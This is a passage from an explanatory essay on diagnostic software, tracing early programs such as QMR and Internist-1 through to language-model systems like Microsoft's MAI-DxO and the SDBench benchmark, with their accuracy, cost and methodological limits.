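*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR and DXplain with two other commercial programs, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered the data in each program's own vocabulary, and each program produced a ranked list of diagnoses.

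The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the four programs, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. But each program also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had missed. A doctor could therefore learn something from any of the programs, but would have to pick out the useful suggestions from the irrelevant ones.

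The study tested how the programs ranked diseases, not how they chose questions. Each program received the whole summary at once, so a good choice of next test could not improve its score.

### Why few doctors used them

Internist-1 accepted only its own exact terms, such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT". Myers reports that QMR also recognized abbreviations such as "PAI ABD RUQ". This saved typing, but the doctor still had to put the patient's story into a vocabulary that eventually reached 5,000 findings.

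The Pittsburgh group gave free copies of an early QMR to doctors who signed up for a tutorial lasting three half-days. They found that even very capable clinicians could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture. Doctors overlooked some of its functions and expected others that it did not have. Masarie left the university in 1990 to sell QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought his company a year or two later. Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because buyers received too little training. By 2010, QMR was no longer on sale.

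Miller estimates that the profiles took about 50 person-years of work in total. To keep them current, the group reran its textbook cases every two or three years and reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten. If each new review took as long as the original two to four weeks, 500 diseases would keep two to eight people busy full time. Borst suggested collecting the data during routine care instead. For instance, a radiologist could record the suspected diagnosis before each examination and, afterward, whether the result had settled it.

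In 2021, *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* still described diagnostic programs as not routinely used. Its proposed reasons include the programs' poor accuracy, doctors' negative views of them, and their tendency to suggest too many diseases rather than risk missing one. This last tendency fits the long lists of diagnoses seen in 1994. Studies had found that such programs could improve doctors' diagnoses, but none had reported a benefit to patients.

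The role of liability is harder to assess. Miller does not mention it in his account of QMR's decline, though he had co-written an article on the legal issues in 1985. It remains a concern with newer systems. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) lists clear rules on liability for errors among the things that would help doctors adopt AI.

Simpler programs did better. Borst describes systems that used a few rules to check a doctor's orders against the hospital's records. One flagged blood transfusions that did not meet accepted criteria, and another suggested adjusting a drug dose when a patient's white-cell count fell. Clinicians accepted these programs readily. The programs required no separate data entry and did not have to choose questions.

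### Turning published cases into encounters

Language models removed two of these obstacles. They accept ordinary sentences, and they learn medicine from text, so nobody has to write disease profiles or estimate thousands of probabilities. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues identify the work of collecting such probabilities as a major reason the early sequential programs did not spread. The group, at Microsoft, includes Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's builders.

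The SDBench test uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or program starts with only two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Internist-1's evaluators, by contrast, entered most of the findings at the start.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. At first, it answered "not available" when the journal had not printed a result. This revealed which tests the real doctors had not ordered and penalized reasonable alternatives, so Nori and colleagues had the Gatekeeper invent results that fitted the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic. After discussing these, they decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

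Inventing results solves the problem of missing ones, but it may make ordering tests look more useful in SDBench than it is in a hospital. The Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, and its invented results have to agree with the rest of the case. Real test results are sometimes misleading, but invented ones may rarely be.

Each test has a dollar price from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. Questions and physical examination together cost $300 per visit, and a visit ends when the doctor or program orders a test. Another question before the first test is therefore free, but going back to questions after a test costs another $300. Like Internist-1's rules, this pricing favours finishing the history and examination before ordering tests.

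A second model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that any error would leave treatment largely unchanged. This is close to Gorry's view that confusing diseases does no harm if it doesn't change the treatment.

### A panel of five imaginary doctors

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors:

- The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and revises it after each finding.
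- The second picks up to three tests per round to separate the leading diseases.
- The third argues against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- The fourth looks for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- The fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty is above a threshold, gives a diagnosis. In one version, it also receives estimated costs and can cancel tests to stay within a budget. Another version, the ensemble, runs several panels on the same case and uses another panel to choose among their answers.

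| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models, and o3 was the most accurate of the models that Nori and colleagues tested without the panel. With o3, the panel mainly reduced costs, much as choosing tests one at a time in Gorry's trials had mainly reduced the number of tests. The version with no budget lowered costs by 40%, but its 3.3-percentage-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

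One case shows how a free question can replace expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues picked this case as an example, but they report that o3 alone tended to keep its initial hypothesis in other cases too.

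The ensemble costs $4,788 more per patient than the budgeted version and produces 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. Gorry's program would have compared that amount with the harm from a mistake. SDBench assigns no dollar value to mistakes and counts them all equally, so it cannot show which version better decided when to stop.

### The doctors' disadvantages

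The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests into a chat window and could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the answers were on the internet. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist.

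The comparison therefore shows that the system outperformed generalists working alone from memory, but it is weak evidence about how the system compares with a hospital. In Internist-1's test, the treating doctors had identified 28 of 43 major diseases (65%) in the journal's cases from 1969. The cases and scoring differed, but the contrast with the generalists' 20% suggests that working conditions matter a great deal.

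In a later version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026, some doctors could use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians were right in 36% of the complex cases with textbooks and online sources, and in 22% without them. MAI-DxO was right in 83%. The study still did not compare it with teams of specialists.

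The original 304 cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not show how often the system finds disease where there is none. The 2026 version added more typical cases from an emergency department. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these, and physicians scored 47%. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the panel's contribution was limited in emergency cases and depended heavily on the underlying model.

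All these results come from simulations. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes describes the study as planned and gives no start date, but Park Jeong-min (2026) writes in a Korean-language report for iNews24 that it has begun.

### Other tests of the same skill

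Other researchers have found larger gaps between naming a disease and investigating it properly. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gave 31 language models 333 clinical tasks and checked whether they asked the questions and took the actions each task required. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly and covered 89.9% of the required questions, but completed only 44.1% of the required actions. It met every requirement in 29.4% of tasks, the highest figure for any model.

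Whether a skipped step is a fault depends on its purpose, so a fixed checklist cannot distinguish an efficient investigation from a lucky guess. By Gorry's criterion, a model saves money when it skips a test that cannot change the diagnosis. But a required step may guard against a rare and dangerous alternative, or prepare for treatment.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested ten models on real patients' records from emergency visits for chest pain, with a cost assigned to each piece of evidence. The best model was right in about half the cases, and every model missed at least a quarter of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so leading commercial models might do better. The models also received the patient's history in one block, so they only had to choose what to examine or test.

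The source of the answers matters too, as it had for Warner's program and Pathfinder. *SymptomAI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini included the right disease in its top five diagnoses in 91.5% of short written cases designed to test symptom checkers, but in only 72.6% of conversations with members of the public about their own symptoms.

Doctors, meanwhile, mostly use AI for other work. In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 physicians, over 80% used it professionally, mainly for documentation and summaries, and 88% said evidence of safety and effectiveness was important to adopting it further.

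### What carried over from the older programs

MAI-DxO keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and chooses tests to separate them, much like Internist-1 in its discriminating mode. But its list has only three entries, and Gorry had warned that a program which considers tests only for the most likely diseases may never find the evidence for another. The doctor who argues against the favourite diagnosis is a safeguard if the language model can think of the missing disease, but it may be weak at this. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate at final diagnoses but worse at listing the possibilities.

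Test costs are also still used, and real prices improve on the uniform cost in most of Gorry's trials. But prices do not measure pain, danger or delay, which Nori and colleagues say a practical system would also have to consider.

The stopping rule, a threshold on certainty, resembles the one in Gorry's kidney program. It is simple, but it ignores the consequences of a mistake. It can prolong testing when the remaining diseases all need the same treatment, or end it while there is still a small chance of a fatal disease. Gorry's 1967 rule avoided both errors because it accounted for the harm from mistakes.

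The largest loss is the table of probabilities. If Pathfinder gave a strange answer, its builders could trace it to one of Nathwani's estimates, correct the estimate and rerun the case. MAI-DxO writes down probabilities for its three leading diseases, but it has no stored figures connecting those diseases to the findings. Its instructions call for updating "in a Bayesian manner", but that does not guarantee that the model follows Bayes' rule.

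Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* claims that this kind of design "promotes auditability". This is partly true, because a doctor can read the debate and see which suspicion led to which test, but reading an argument for a test is different from checking the numbers behind it.

Some researchers have tried to bring the calculation back. ACTMED, a 2025 system by Estévez and colleagues, uses a language model to predict the possible results of each test and how they would change the diagnosis, then selects the test expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The kidney program's first phase used the same method, but with a specialist's estimates instead of a language model's.

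Such a calculation needs a list of tests to compare and some idea of their possible results. *GraphDx* (2026) presents another system for sequential diagnosis that takes cost into account. It leaves ACTMED and two related systems out of its comparison because they choose from fixed lists of symptoms or tests, whereas GraphDx and MAI-DxO can request anything they can put into words.
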